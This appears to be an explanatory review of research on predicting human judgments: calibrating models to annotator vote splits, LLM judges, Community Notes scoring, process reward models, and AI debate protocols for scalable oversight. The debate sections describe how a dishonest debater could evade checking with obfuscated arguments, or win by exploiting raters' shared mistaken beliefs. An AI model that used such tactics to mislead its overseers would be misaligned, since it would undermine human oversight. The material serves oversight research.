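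They also show that calibrating to majority labels can increase a model's error on individual votes. In an artificial dataset, annotators split 70 to 30 on one cluster of items and agreed on the rest. Temperature scaling against majority labels reduced the error on those labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the error on randomly drawn votes from 6.3% to 9.6%. The majority label for the contested cluster was always the same, so the procedure pushed the model towards certainty.

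Fitting the same single number to the votes removes most of the error. On 3,113 ChaosNLI items, half of them used for fitting, a larger version of RoBERTa had an error of 27.8% before any correction. Temperature scaling reduced it to 10.6% with majority labels and 3.2% with the full vote split. Using just one randomly chosen vote per item reduced it to 2.8%. The theory of proper scoring rules predicts this, since a single vote is an unbiased sample of the crowd. Tao and colleagues report similar gains on two sets of skin images, but they simulated the dermatologists' votes, so those results don't show how well the method fits real doctors' votes.

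### Recalibrating, retraining and prompting

A developer who already has a model trained on majority labels may not need to retrain it. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 Instagram comments that five crowd workers had each rated for cyberbullying severity. All five agreed on the level for only 4.1% of the comments. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a comment was mild, moderate or severe, then tried several corrections and measured how closely its forecasts matched the workers' votes after each one.

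| Version of the model | Brier score against the votes |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 |
| Temperature scaling, using majority labels | 0.182 |
| A more flexible correction, using majority labels | 0.164 |
| A 12-number correction, using the vote splits | 0.144 |
| Retrained on the vote splits, with the same kind of correction | 0.137 |
| Best possible score against five votes, by simulation | 0.069 |

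Most of the improvement came from making an overconfident model less confident, which required no information about how annotators had split. Retraining on the splits added little. Without the 12-number correction, a retrained model scored 0.155, worse than the old model with it.

These differences barely showed up in accuracy. The five strongest of the 11 systems compared all scored between 0.68 and 0.70 on a standard measure of agreement with the majority. On two other datasets, about irony and abuse, temperature scaling again gave most of the available gain. The counterpart of the 12-number correction added nothing further there, so the best kind of correction depends on the data.

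Training can help more when a model starts out as a general-purpose judge. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, fine-tuned two small language models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to predict the probability *p* that a rater would prefer the second of two chatbot responses. One training set had 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, and the models learned to reproduce the vote share. The other had 50,000 pairs with one vote each, and the models learned by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the rater preferred the second response and 0 otherwise.

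For the same total number of votes, using more pairs with one vote each worked better than using fewer pairs with several votes each. On 1,000 new pairs, Gemma's squared error against the vote share was 0.126 when it just stated a probability, 0.076 after reinforcement learning, and 0.097 after training on vote shares. Qwen's errors were 0.182, 0.089, and 0.114, respectively. Reinforcement learning also made the verdicts depend less on the order of the responses. Qwen's rate of reaching the same verdict after a swap rose from 50% to 90%.

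Temperature scaling was again competitive with reinforcement learning. It gave Gemma a squared error of 0.084 and a slightly lower calibration error than reinforcement learning did, using much less compute.

Li and colleagues got nearly all of their votes from an AI model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which they asked to judge each pair of answers while playing a randomly chosen persona. Their main results therefore show that a model can learn to predict a simulated crowd. They also tested the fine-tuned Gemma on about 1,000 items that three human experts had judged. It agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4, but the test didn't measure how well it predicted how the experts' votes split.

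Two studies that used real votes suggest that prompting alone works less well. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had each labelled with emotions such as gratitude or annoyance. They asked GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to label each comment 40 times, and treated the spread of each model's answers as its forecast. Together with a second dataset, this produced 640,000 responses.

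The forecasts were far from the human votes. On a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, the four prompted models scored between 0.45 and 0.59, while a small RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the same kind of comment scored 0.30. The prompted models also predicted poorly which comments people would disagree about. The rank correlation between their uncertainty and the annotators' was between 0.20 and 0.24, compared with 0.47 for the fine-tuned model. They did best on emotions that people tend to name outright, such as gratitude and love, and worst on those that readers must infer, such as approval and realisation. Recalibration narrowed the gap by 12% to 14% for three of the prompted models but barely narrowed it for Qwen.

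The method may explain part of the gap. Asking a model the same question 40 times measures how much its own answers vary, which may differ from how much people's answers vary. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared repeated sampling with asking the model what proportion of annotators would say yes. On randomly chosen items, the direct question gave forecasts closer to the votes in 92.5% of 120 matched comparisons. Sampling was better only for predicting the majority's answer.

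Ni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reasoning helps models predict human verdicts. They tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses. Some were DeepSeek-R1 models, trained to reason at length about problems with checkable answers. Others were built on the same base models but had ordinary training on human feedback, and the researchers ran these with and without an instruction to think step by step.

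Step-by-step reasoning helped the ordinary models in about 70% of comparisons. But on items where annotators were closely divided, the R1 models beat the ordinary ones in only 18% of comparisons, and making them reason for longer didn't reliably help. The researchers read 40 examples where the largest models of each kind disagreed. In 85% of them, the R1 model's reasoning relied on everyone applying the labelling guidelines in the same way, whereas the ordinary model's reasoning took into account people with different backgrounds. This difference plausibly explains the R1 models' weaker results, but a small sample from one family of 2025 models can't establish that training on checkable answers generally has this effect.

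Even the better methods did poorly on the closely divided items. The researchers chose items where the minority had between a third and half of the votes, so always answering 0.50 would have been off from the true share by at most 0.17. Averaged over model sizes, the prompted models were off by 0.19 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and prompt. ModernBERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned on thousands of human votes, was off by 0.15 or less on four of the five datasets.

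Fine-tuning didn't always work better than prompting. On ordinary pairs of chatbot responses, the small fine-tuned models' uncertainty had almost no correlation with annotators' disagreement (0.02 at most), while the best prompted model reached 0.23. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt improved forecasts for hate speech but worsened them for chatbot preferences. To choose a method, a developer needs more than these averages, including at least a small set of repeated human votes on the task.

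### Whose verdicts do models predict worst?

A model can predict a crowd's overall verdicts well and still predict some groups within it less well. Bisharat and colleagues checked for this in their irony dataset, which recorded annotators' gender. Men and women called about the same share of items ironic, but their majorities disagreed on 26% of them. A model trained on majority labels predicted men's votes better than women's, with Brier scores of 0.283 and 0.318. Training on the full split of votes and recalibrating improved the scores to 0.205 and 0.244 but did not narrow the gap.

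A single forecast can't match two groups that disagree about the same item, however well the model is trained. But the figures don't prove that the model favours men. The researchers note that women's votes may have been fewer or more varied, which would raise the lowest score any model could achieve.

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, tried to predict individuals' judgments instead. They hired 32 trained annotators, who made 4,200 judgments about which of two chatbot responses was more helpful or less harmful, with "neutral" as a third option. The researchers then showed a language model up to eight of a person's past judgments and asked it to predict new ones. Some versions also included a log of the person's clicks and reading times, or a transcript of the person explaining their decisions afterwards.

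The explanations helped most, but they took about five times as long to collect as the logs. The logs often made predictions worse. With eight examples and explanations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 48% to 58% for harmlessness and from 50% to 56% for helpfulness. But the average gains over all versions were only 2.8 and 1.4 percentage points, and the method was not significantly better than always predicting the person's most common answer.

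On both tasks, the method was worse at predicting people who often disagreed with other annotators or often chose "neutral". The effect of neutral answers was strongest for helpfulness, where the correlation between how often people chose "neutral" and how accurately the method predicted their answers was −0.89. When an annotator departed from the consensus, the method predicted their answer 36% to 37% of the time, barely more than the 33% expected from random guessing. No one judged the same item twice, so some of the hard-to-predict annotators may simply be inconsistent. But if developers replaced human annotators with such a model, they would lose dissenting views first.

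Models' uncertainty is also a poor guide to which verdicts are contested. In the cyberbullying study, the model's uncertainty identified comments that had divided the annotators with a score of only 0.54, where 0.50 is chance, and recalibration didn't help. The models' forecasts fitted worst when all five annotators agreed, because models trained on split votes rarely predict near-certainty. A moderator could therefore rely on such a model's average uncertainty, but not use it to choose which comments to review.

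### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

The models in all these studies predict fairly quick verdicts. The 2018 project by Evans and colleagues, run with the research organisation Ought, aimed to predict the judgment a person reaches after thinking or research. Ought's web page *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes the aim as well-calibrated predictions of human judgments on tasks that may require general intelligence. The model was also meant to recognise unfamiliar questions and act cautiously, for example by asking a person for guidance.

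The researchers collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. In the main experiment, volunteers gave the probability that a statement was true and could revise it twice as time passed. They had just over four minutes in total for an estimation puzzle and eight minutes for a political statement, which they could research online. The algorithms had to predict the final probability. Their training data included the earlier answers, and in the hardest version the researchers hid the final answers for 97% of the examples.

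Hiding the slow answers raised the best algorithm's squared error only slightly, from 0.123 to 0.127 on political statements and from 0.098 to 0.114 on puzzles. But always predicting 50% gave errors of 0.137 and 0.138, so the algorithm had little accuracy to lose on political statements. The small increase there is therefore weak evidence that quick judgments can substitute for slow ones.

Knowing the truth wasn't enough to predict people's answers well, either. A hypothetical forecaster who knew every correct answer and predicted that each person would give it with full confidence had errors of 0.242 on political statements and 0.216 on puzzles. This was much worse than always predicting 50%, because people hedged and made mistakes. A forecaster who also knew how confident people usually were about true and false statements had an error of 0.112 on political statements, lower than any of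 the real algorithms.

Evans and colleagues blamed the small amount of data as well as the similarity of quick and slow answers. Most people answered only a handful of questions, and they couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally skilled, which left algorithms with no stable differences between people to learn. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the models of the time to learn to predict from the wording which questions people would find hard. The best algorithm on political statements ignored both the wording and the person's identity.

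Current language models could make far better use of the wording, but they wouldn't make quick and slow answers differ more or supply more data on each person. The researchers recommended tasks on which each extra bit of work improves the answer, much more data from each person, and richer responses than a single probability. They had tried one such task, which asked volunteer researchers to judge how useful machine-learning papers were to them, but too few took part.

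### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

Researchers often test whether a crowd judges facts accurately by comparing ordinary people's ratings of news stories with those of professional fact-checkers. The result depends heavily on how they make the comparison.

*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) re-examines an influential finding that a panel of laypeople can do better than a single fact-checker. The earlier researchers had measured how closely the panel matched the average of three fact-checkers, but how closely each fact-checker matched only one other. This favoured the panel, because averaging removes some individual errors, which makes the average easier to match. When the panel also had to match a single fact-checker, it did worse than another fact-checker did.

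An example with invented figures shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half of the variation in each fact-checker's ratings reflects the story's real accuracy and the rest is independent noise. Two fact-checkers' ratings then correlate at 0.50. If a lay panel's ratings correlate at 0.60 with real accuracy, they correlate at 0.42 with one fact-checker's ratings and at 0.52 with the average of three. Compared with the 0.50 correlation between fact-checkers, the panel looks worse than a professional when scored against one fact-checker and better when scored against the average of three.

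The paper also cites earlier accuracy figures of 62% for the majority vote of 25 randomly chosen people and 69% for a single journalist. The seven-point gap is modest, and a crowd can rate far more stories than a newsroom can. In the paper's own experiment, crowd workers made better judgments, with less partisan bias, when they looked for evidence or reviewed evidence that others had found. A model trained to predict verdicts would therefore have a better target if the raters had done some research first.

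Experts don't always agree. *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020) compared crowd ratings with those of experts in journalism and in science. In several cases, scientists gave low scores to short, factual news reports that journalists gave the top score of 5. The crowd's ratings were closer to the experts' on opinion articles and on articles from left-leaning sources. How reliable a crowd looks might therefore depend on which articles and experts the researchers chose.

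### How Community Notes scores agreement

Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, uses verdicts from a crowd without simply counting them. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if it wins support from people who usually disagree. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the system's original title, describes the scoring method, which fits the following equation to all the ratings:

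predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the general level of ratings, *i*ᵤ is how generous rater *u* is, and *i*ₙ is the helpfulness of note *n*. The last term accounts for viewpoint by raising the prediction when the rater's position, *f*ᵤ, and the note's, *f*ₙ, are on the same side, and lowering it when they are on opposite sides. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the algorithm infers the raters' positions by finding those that best explain the differences in how they vote, without anyone labeling them as left-wing or right-wing.

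An invented example shows how this differs from a simple average. Suppose 80% of raters have a position of +1 and 20% have a position of −1, *μ* is 0.2, and all raters are equally generous. Both camps give note A an average rating of 0.7. The larger camp gives note B an average of 1.0 and the smaller camp gives it 0.1, so B has the higher overall average, 0.82 against 0.70. But the equation fits A's ratings with a helpfulness of 0.5 and no viewpoint term, and B's with a helpfulness of only 0.35 and a viewpoint term of 0.45.

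X requires a helpfulness of at least 0.40, so it could publish A but not B. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), a note must also have a viewpoint term between −0.5 and 0.5 and pass several other checks. X refits the model every hour to ratings from about 1.5 million people on about 3 million notes.

The fitting procedure is deliberately cautious about scoring a note as helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that it penalizes the helpfulness and generosity terms five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms, so the model tends to attribute ratings to viewpoint rather than helpfulness when viewpoint can explain them. *Needs More Ratings* calculates that the penalty works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero. A note that would score 0.60 with unlimited ratings then needs about 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one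 that would score 0.50 needs about 36.

In effect, the helpfulness score estimates how an average rater with no leaning would judge the note. This prevents a large camp from publishing a note just because it suits its side, but it doesn't remove errors that the camps share. In the American survey of beliefs about the brain, 93% of the public accepted the myth of learning styles. If that public were split into two equal camps, at least 86% of each would have accepted it.

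The method also measures only one kind of disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that X's version places raters and notes on a single line to avoid overfitting limited data. If people also differ in another way, such as how much they trust official sources, a note could appeal to people in both political camps, but only to those who share the same attitude to officials.

Raters may have reason to guess what others will say. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) notes that people who rate a note as helpful may receive negative feedback if the system later classes the note as unhelpful. Raters who want to avoid this have an incentive to predict the classification rather than give their own opinion. If they do, their ratings contain less independent information about the note.

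### Notes written by AI

AI systems now write many of the notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers supported an 86% increase in the number of notes that raters found helpful enough for X to show widely. Most of these were on posts where no person had proposed a note. People still rate every note, but X uses models to predict which notes raters are most likely to endorse and directs their attention to those.

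People can also improve an AI draft before it reaches the public. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature that X introduced in February 2026, in which the AI model Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared fact-checking notes written by an AI on X with notes written by people. Raters found 13.1% of the AI's notes helpful enough to publish, against 18.0% of the human ones. Yet the AI had a higher success rate than 85% of human writers. Both results can hold because prolific writers have more weight in the overall human rate, while the ranking counts each writer once. Among people who had written at least 30 notes, the AI still did better than 78%.

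The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the AI notes, which tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. Every note in effect starts with about nine ratings of zero, so a late note with few ratings can miss the threshold even if its raters like it as much as others liked an earlier note. The average helpfulness scores were almost the same, at 0.25 for AI notes and 0.24 for human notes. None of these figures measures how many notes were accurate. Measuring that would require checking a sample of the notes, including those that raters rejected, against the evidence.

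## How can a model predict endorsement of each step in an argument?

When an argument is long, a trainer can ask evaluators to judge one step at a time instead of the whole argument. Each evaluator then has less to read, and a rejection shows where the argument went wrong. A model trained on these verdicts estimates *e* for every step. Researchers use such estimates to score solutions to mathematics problems, and in debate protocols where two AI models argue over a long chain of reasoning and people check only the disputed step.

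### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the result. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained an influential early process reward model in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions, one step per line, to problems from MATH, a dataset of difficult mathematics questions. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. A positive step was correct and reasonable, and a neutral step was ambiguous, for example because it was valid but subtly misleading. The published dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

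The reward model learned to predict these labels under log loss, a proper scoring rule, so its score for a step estimates the probability that a labeller would accept it. Lightman and colleagues say one advantage of the method is that it rewards a "human-endorsed chain-of-thought". The endorsement probability also depends on whether neutral labels count as positive or negative, which the researchers could choose when they used the model. If labellers would mark a step positive 70% of the time, neutral 20% and negative 10%, its endorsement probability is 0.90 if neutral counts as positive and 0.70 if it counts as negative.

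In this setting, endorsement was a useful guide to truth. The researchers had the model choose the best of many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the final answer in its chosen solution matched the answer key 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model. This is evidence of accuracy because the answer key doesn't depend on the labellers' opinions, although checking final answers can't reveal faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right one.

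The answer key also helped the researchers decide which solutions to label. They looked for solutions that the current reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the model must have missed at least one mistake in each. In a smaller experiment, which used a large reward model in place of human labellers, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. Where nobody can check the final answer, a trainer has no way to find the convincing wrong solutions, which are the ones where *e* and *t* are furthest apart.

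### Why step scores don't add up to truth

Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the scores of its steps. Suppose an argument needs all 20 of its steps to be correct, and each has a 0.95 chance of being correct. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all correct is 0.95²⁰, about 0.36. For the whole argument to have a 0.95 chance, each step would need a chance of about 0.997.

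Steps in a real argument are rarely independent. Without independence, we can conclude only from 20 scores of 0.95 that the chance of every step being right is between 0 and 0.95. It is 0.95 if the errors always occur together, and 0 if there is always exactly one wrong step, equally likely to be any of the 20.

Shared blind spots cause a further problem when the scores predict endorsement. Suppose all 20 steps of an argument rely on a formula that doesn't apply to the problem, and 95% of labellers don't know this. The same people accept every step, so a randomly chosen labeller has a 0.95 chance of accepting the whole argument, even though it is unsound. Multiplying the step scores gives 0.36, which underestimates endorsement and overestimates the chance that the argument is sound.

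PRM800K avoids part of this problem because its labels stop at the first mistake. A step's score therefore estimates the chance that a labeller accepts it after accepting all the earlier ones. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these conditional chances is the chance that the labeller accepts the whole solution, even if the steps are not independent. In the example above, an ideal model would give the first step 0.95 and every later step close to 1. The product would be a good estimate of *e* for the argument, but *t* would still be near 0.

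*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) notes that conventional process reward models classify steps without modelling how one stage of reasoning depends on the last. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

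Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, have a model predict which step contains the first error, instead of scoring each step separately. The model divides its probability among the steps and the answer "none", so the probability of "none" is the chance that the whole solution is correct. If a five-step solution gets 0.6 for "none", 0.3 for step 3 and 0.1 for step 5, its chance of being correct is 0.6, and there are no step scores to multiply. On a standard benchmark, the model scored 0.772 at locating first errors, compared with 0.722 for a dedicated process reward model.

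### Calibrating step scores

Human labels on steps are expensive, so trainers often use an AI judge or rollouts instead. In a rollout, a model finishes the solution from a given step, and the trainer repeats this many times to see how often the final answer is right. A model trained on these results predicts how likely a step is to lead to a right answer, which differs from both whether people would endorse the step and whether it is correct. A correct first step in a very hard problem might lead to a right answer 10% of the time, while a mistake that the model usually corrects later might lead to one 80% of the time.

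*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) interprets the scores of process reward models as chances of eventual success and finds that leading models often overestimate those chances. Such a model can still rank solutions correctly. For example, if two partial solutions have success chances of 0.5 and 0.2, the model might score them 0.9 and 0.6. But a developer who used the 0.9 to decide how many attempts to make would make too few, because two attempts would seem to have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once when the real chance is 75%.

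In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) correct the scores with a method that also produces confidence bounds. The method substantially improved calibration on mathematics problems, but only for reward models that already ranked solutions reliably. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) deals with noise in the labels. Three successes in four rollouts and 75 in 100 both suggest a success chance of 0.75, but the larger sample is much stronger evidence. Its model therefore outputs a distribution over possible success chances, and the spread shows how far to trust the score.

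Calibration can also fail when the problems get harder. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated their model on about 1,000 labelled answers and then used it to train a smaller model. On problems that the smaller model mostly got wrong, the average predicted chance of a correct final answer was 0.28, but the share of answers that were correct was 0.17.

### A debate over one human judgment

People can't check every step of a very long argument, and a model that scores the steps for them may be wrong. In AI debate, one model defends an answer, a competing model looks for mistakes, and a person settles the disagreement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. "Doubly-efficient" means an honest debater needs little more computation than it would take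 to solve the problem, and the verifier, which runs the checks, needs far less.

The theory represents people as a human-judgment oracle, a black box that answers questions as a human judge would. A plan in ordinary language determines which questions go to the oracle and what happens after each answer. In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Debater A writes out every step of the plan, debater B points to a step it considers wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. If A's conclusion is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest B can find it by carrying out the plan itself.

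Disagreement among people makes this harder. If three-quarters of raters would call a study flawed, either answer could come from a real rater, so B can't show that one of them is a mistake. B can only show that A has the proportions wrong. In the stochastic protocol, the oracle therefore answers each question at random with a fixed probability, and A has to state that probability. Each round goes as follows:

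1. A reports the probability that the next bit in the record of the computation is 1. If the step calls for a judgment, this is the chance that a human says yes.
2. A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop any whole part. The bit is 1 if the result is no greater than A's probability, and 0 otherwise.
3. B either lets the debate continue or stops it and disputes A's probability.
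4. After a dispute, the verifier collects many fresh verdicts on the question. A loses if its probability differs from the share of yes answers by a set tolerance or more, and otherwise wins.

If B never objects, the last bit decides the debate. The joint coin flip in the second step prevents either debater from choosing convenient answers. If the debaters pick 0.83 and 0.41, the sum is 1.24 and its fractional part is 0.24, so the bit is 1 if A reported 0.75. The fractional part is uniformly random as long as one debater picks its number at random.

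Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to search for studies, exclude any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes human judgment. Suppose A leaves out a study and reports a 3/4 chance that a human would see a flaw in it. If B disputes this, human raters judge the study. A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise B wins.

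The protocol rewards A for predicting raters' judgments, whether or not the study is actually flawed. A would lose the dispute if 95% of raters saw the flaw, even though nearly everyone agreed with its decision to exclude the study, but it would win if exactly 75% saw a flaw that didn't exist.

During training, the debaters use their own knowledge to predict human answers, and only the verifier consults real people. Once the models are in use, nobody collects verdicts. The user trusts A's output unless B objects, so it matters even more that both models predict endorsement well.

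### What the guarantee costs

Small errors in A's probabilities can add up over a long plan. To limit this, the theory uses a number *K*, the Lipschitz constant, which measures how sensitive the plan's conclusion is to those probabilities. If the probability of a yes on every question changes by at most ε, the probability that the plan ends in a yes must change by less than *K*ε. A plan that picks one of 100 judgments at random and adopts it has a *K* of about 1, because its probability of ending in a yes is the average of the probabilities for the 100 judgments. A plan that needs 20 yes answers in a row can have a *K* of up to 20.

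The protocol sets *d* to 150*K*, rounded up, and the tolerance in a dispute to 1/(4*d*). The protocol applies to plans that would end in a yes more than two-thirds of the time when yes is the right answer, and less than a third of the time when it isn't. If the right answer is yes, an honest A wins with a probability of at least 3/5, whatever B does. If it is no, an honest B limits A's chance of winning to at most 2/5. Taking the majority result of about 130 debates would raise the 3/5 to roughly 99%.

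The 150 comes from the proof. If A's probabilities are all within 1/*d* of the true ones, the errors shift the final probability by less than *K*/*d*, which is at most 1/150. The proof subtracts 1/150 from 2/3, then multiplies by 49/50 twice to allow for unlucky samples, which leaves about 0.634, slightly more than 3/5.

These constants would be hopeless in practice. With *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, so A has to predict the share of raters who see a flaw to within about a sixth of a percentage point. The verifier draws 192*d*² ln 100 verdicts to check a disputed step, which is

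192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The proof uses a loose bound, but an ordinary statistical calculation with the same margin for error still gives about 1.5 million verdicts when the true share is 3/4. The number required grows with the square of *K*. For the plan that needs 20 yes answers in a row, the formula gives about 8 billion.

The theorem is valuable because its formula doesn't include the length of the plan. If *K* stayed at 1, twenty million verdicts would be enough to check a debate over a billion steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the verifier saves work only when *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps.

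The required precision is also far beyond that of current predictors of human verdicts. The fine-tuned Gemma model described earlier predicted the votes of a simulated crowd with a squared error of 0.076, or a typical miss of about 0.28. That is more than 160 times the tolerance, though part of the miss comes from sampling noise. The researchers acknowledge that their theory may overestimate how well AI systems can simulate human judgment, and ask whether an approximate simulation could be enough.

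Most of these ratings are needed because raters disagree, and it takes a large sample to measure a percentage precisely. When the answer is fixed, a single check can settle whether it is right. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of debate with no randomness and counts how many bits the verifier must read. For a computation with *s* logical operations, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits: 20 to read where B says the error is, and three to check A's result there against its two inputs.

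### When nobody can find the flaw

In doubly-efficient debate, A has to write out the full argument in steps that a person could check. For a large piece of software, this would mean explaining how and why every part works. Recursive debate requires less of A, who starts by splitting a claim into a few subclaims. B picks one to challenge, A splits that one, and so on until a person can easily judge what remains.

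Recursive debate fails if B knows that an argument is wrong but can't tell where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A claims that the number is prime. Both debaters know from a quick test that it isn't. A then divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one of these subclaims is false, but B would have to factor the number to find it, and no known method can do that efficiently. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

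Prover-estimator debate gives B, the estimator, an easier job. In each round, the prover first labels the estimator's earlier probability for the main claim as too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims. The estimator then only has to assign a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims, and the prover picks a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, the protocol compares the estimator's probability with a human judgment.

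The prover earns points by predicting inconsistencies. Suppose the estimator gave the main claim a probability of 0.9, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 0.6. If the prover predicted 0.9 was too high, it gains 0.3 on average, multiplied by a weight that grows from round to round. If it predicted 0.9 was too low, it loses the same amount. The growing weights ensure that an honest prover that catches a late inconsistency recovers more than it lost in earlier rounds.

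A prover with an obfuscated argument gains little from these rules. Suppose it offers 20 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator assigns probabilities to combinations of subclaims, so it can give each one a 0.95 chance of being true and still give no chance that all 20 are. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 0.05, and the prover can't find the false one, where the estimate is badly wrong.

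The oracle here always gives the same answer to a question, so a probability of 0.9 expresses the estimator's uncertainty about that answer. In the caffeine debate, A would report 0.9 to predict that 90% of raters will agree. To debate the caffeine study with a deterministic oracle, a designer would first have to turn the raters' split into one answer, for example by taking the majority's view that the study is flawed. An estimator who knew that three-quarters of raters saw the flaw should then report a probability close to 1, rather than the 0.75 that is correct in the stochastic protocol.

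Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a limited amount of extra computation is enough for the estimator to avoid losing to any dishonest prover, on average over many questions. This amount rises roughly eightfold with each additional subclaim, so the prover can offer only a few at a time. An honest prover can also win if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is stable.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

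An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims can't easily overturn its conclusion. More exactly, it is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. The first version of the theorem, published in 2025, defined stability incorrectly, using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

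If the prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects its claim even if the claim is true. The researchers regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true from false conclusions when the arguments for them are unstable.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a simpler protocol. Its example is a claim that is true if a majority of the papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose the first debater, Alice, says that two-thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If the second debater, Bob, picks at random from the papers she counts as supporting the claim, he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking one she misdescribed, without needing to know which they are.

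Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. A single misdescribed paper would reverse the majority, so Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new protocol he can instead object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

Bob measures sensitivity by giving each subclaim a weight. Any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and he looks for the weights that meet this condition with the smallest sum. This sum, called the fractional block sensitivity, equals the ρ in the definition of stability. If it is below an agreed limit, Bob picks a subclaim at random in proportion to the weights, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The table applies this method to three arguments.

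| Alice's argument | Weights | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim, if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 1/17 on each of the 66 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 on each of the 50 | 50 | at least 2% |
| All 20 steps of a chain are correct | 1 on each of the 20 | 20 | at least 5% |

The chances multiply when a debate has several levels. With three levels and a ρ of 4 at each, Bob exposes a false claim in at least 1 debate in 64, so he has a 95% chance of exposing it at least once in about 190 debates. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would take 970,299 human judgments.

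Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Their guarantee holds for every question rather than on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, the estimator's winning strategy depends on how the prover plays. The new protocol also uses yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. One debater, Alice, answers yes or no to every subclaim, and then the other, Bob, picks one. To be sure of winning honestly, Alice must therefore be able to answer every subclaim correctly at every level.

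They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn how people judge only by asking them questions. Long chains in which every step matters, including most mathematical proofs, therefore still take a lot of work to check by debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit computer-checkable proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate only the rest.

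### When the human judgments are wrong

All these guarantees are relative to the oracle. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal work on debate treats human judgments as defining what is correct. In the caffeine example, suppose raters wrongly believe that any study with fewer than 200 participants is flawed. A can predict this belief precisely, exclude one good study after another and win every dispute, so the review ends up biased even though the debate works as designed. B can detect the error but can't win by pointing it out, because the verifier would only query more people who share the belief.

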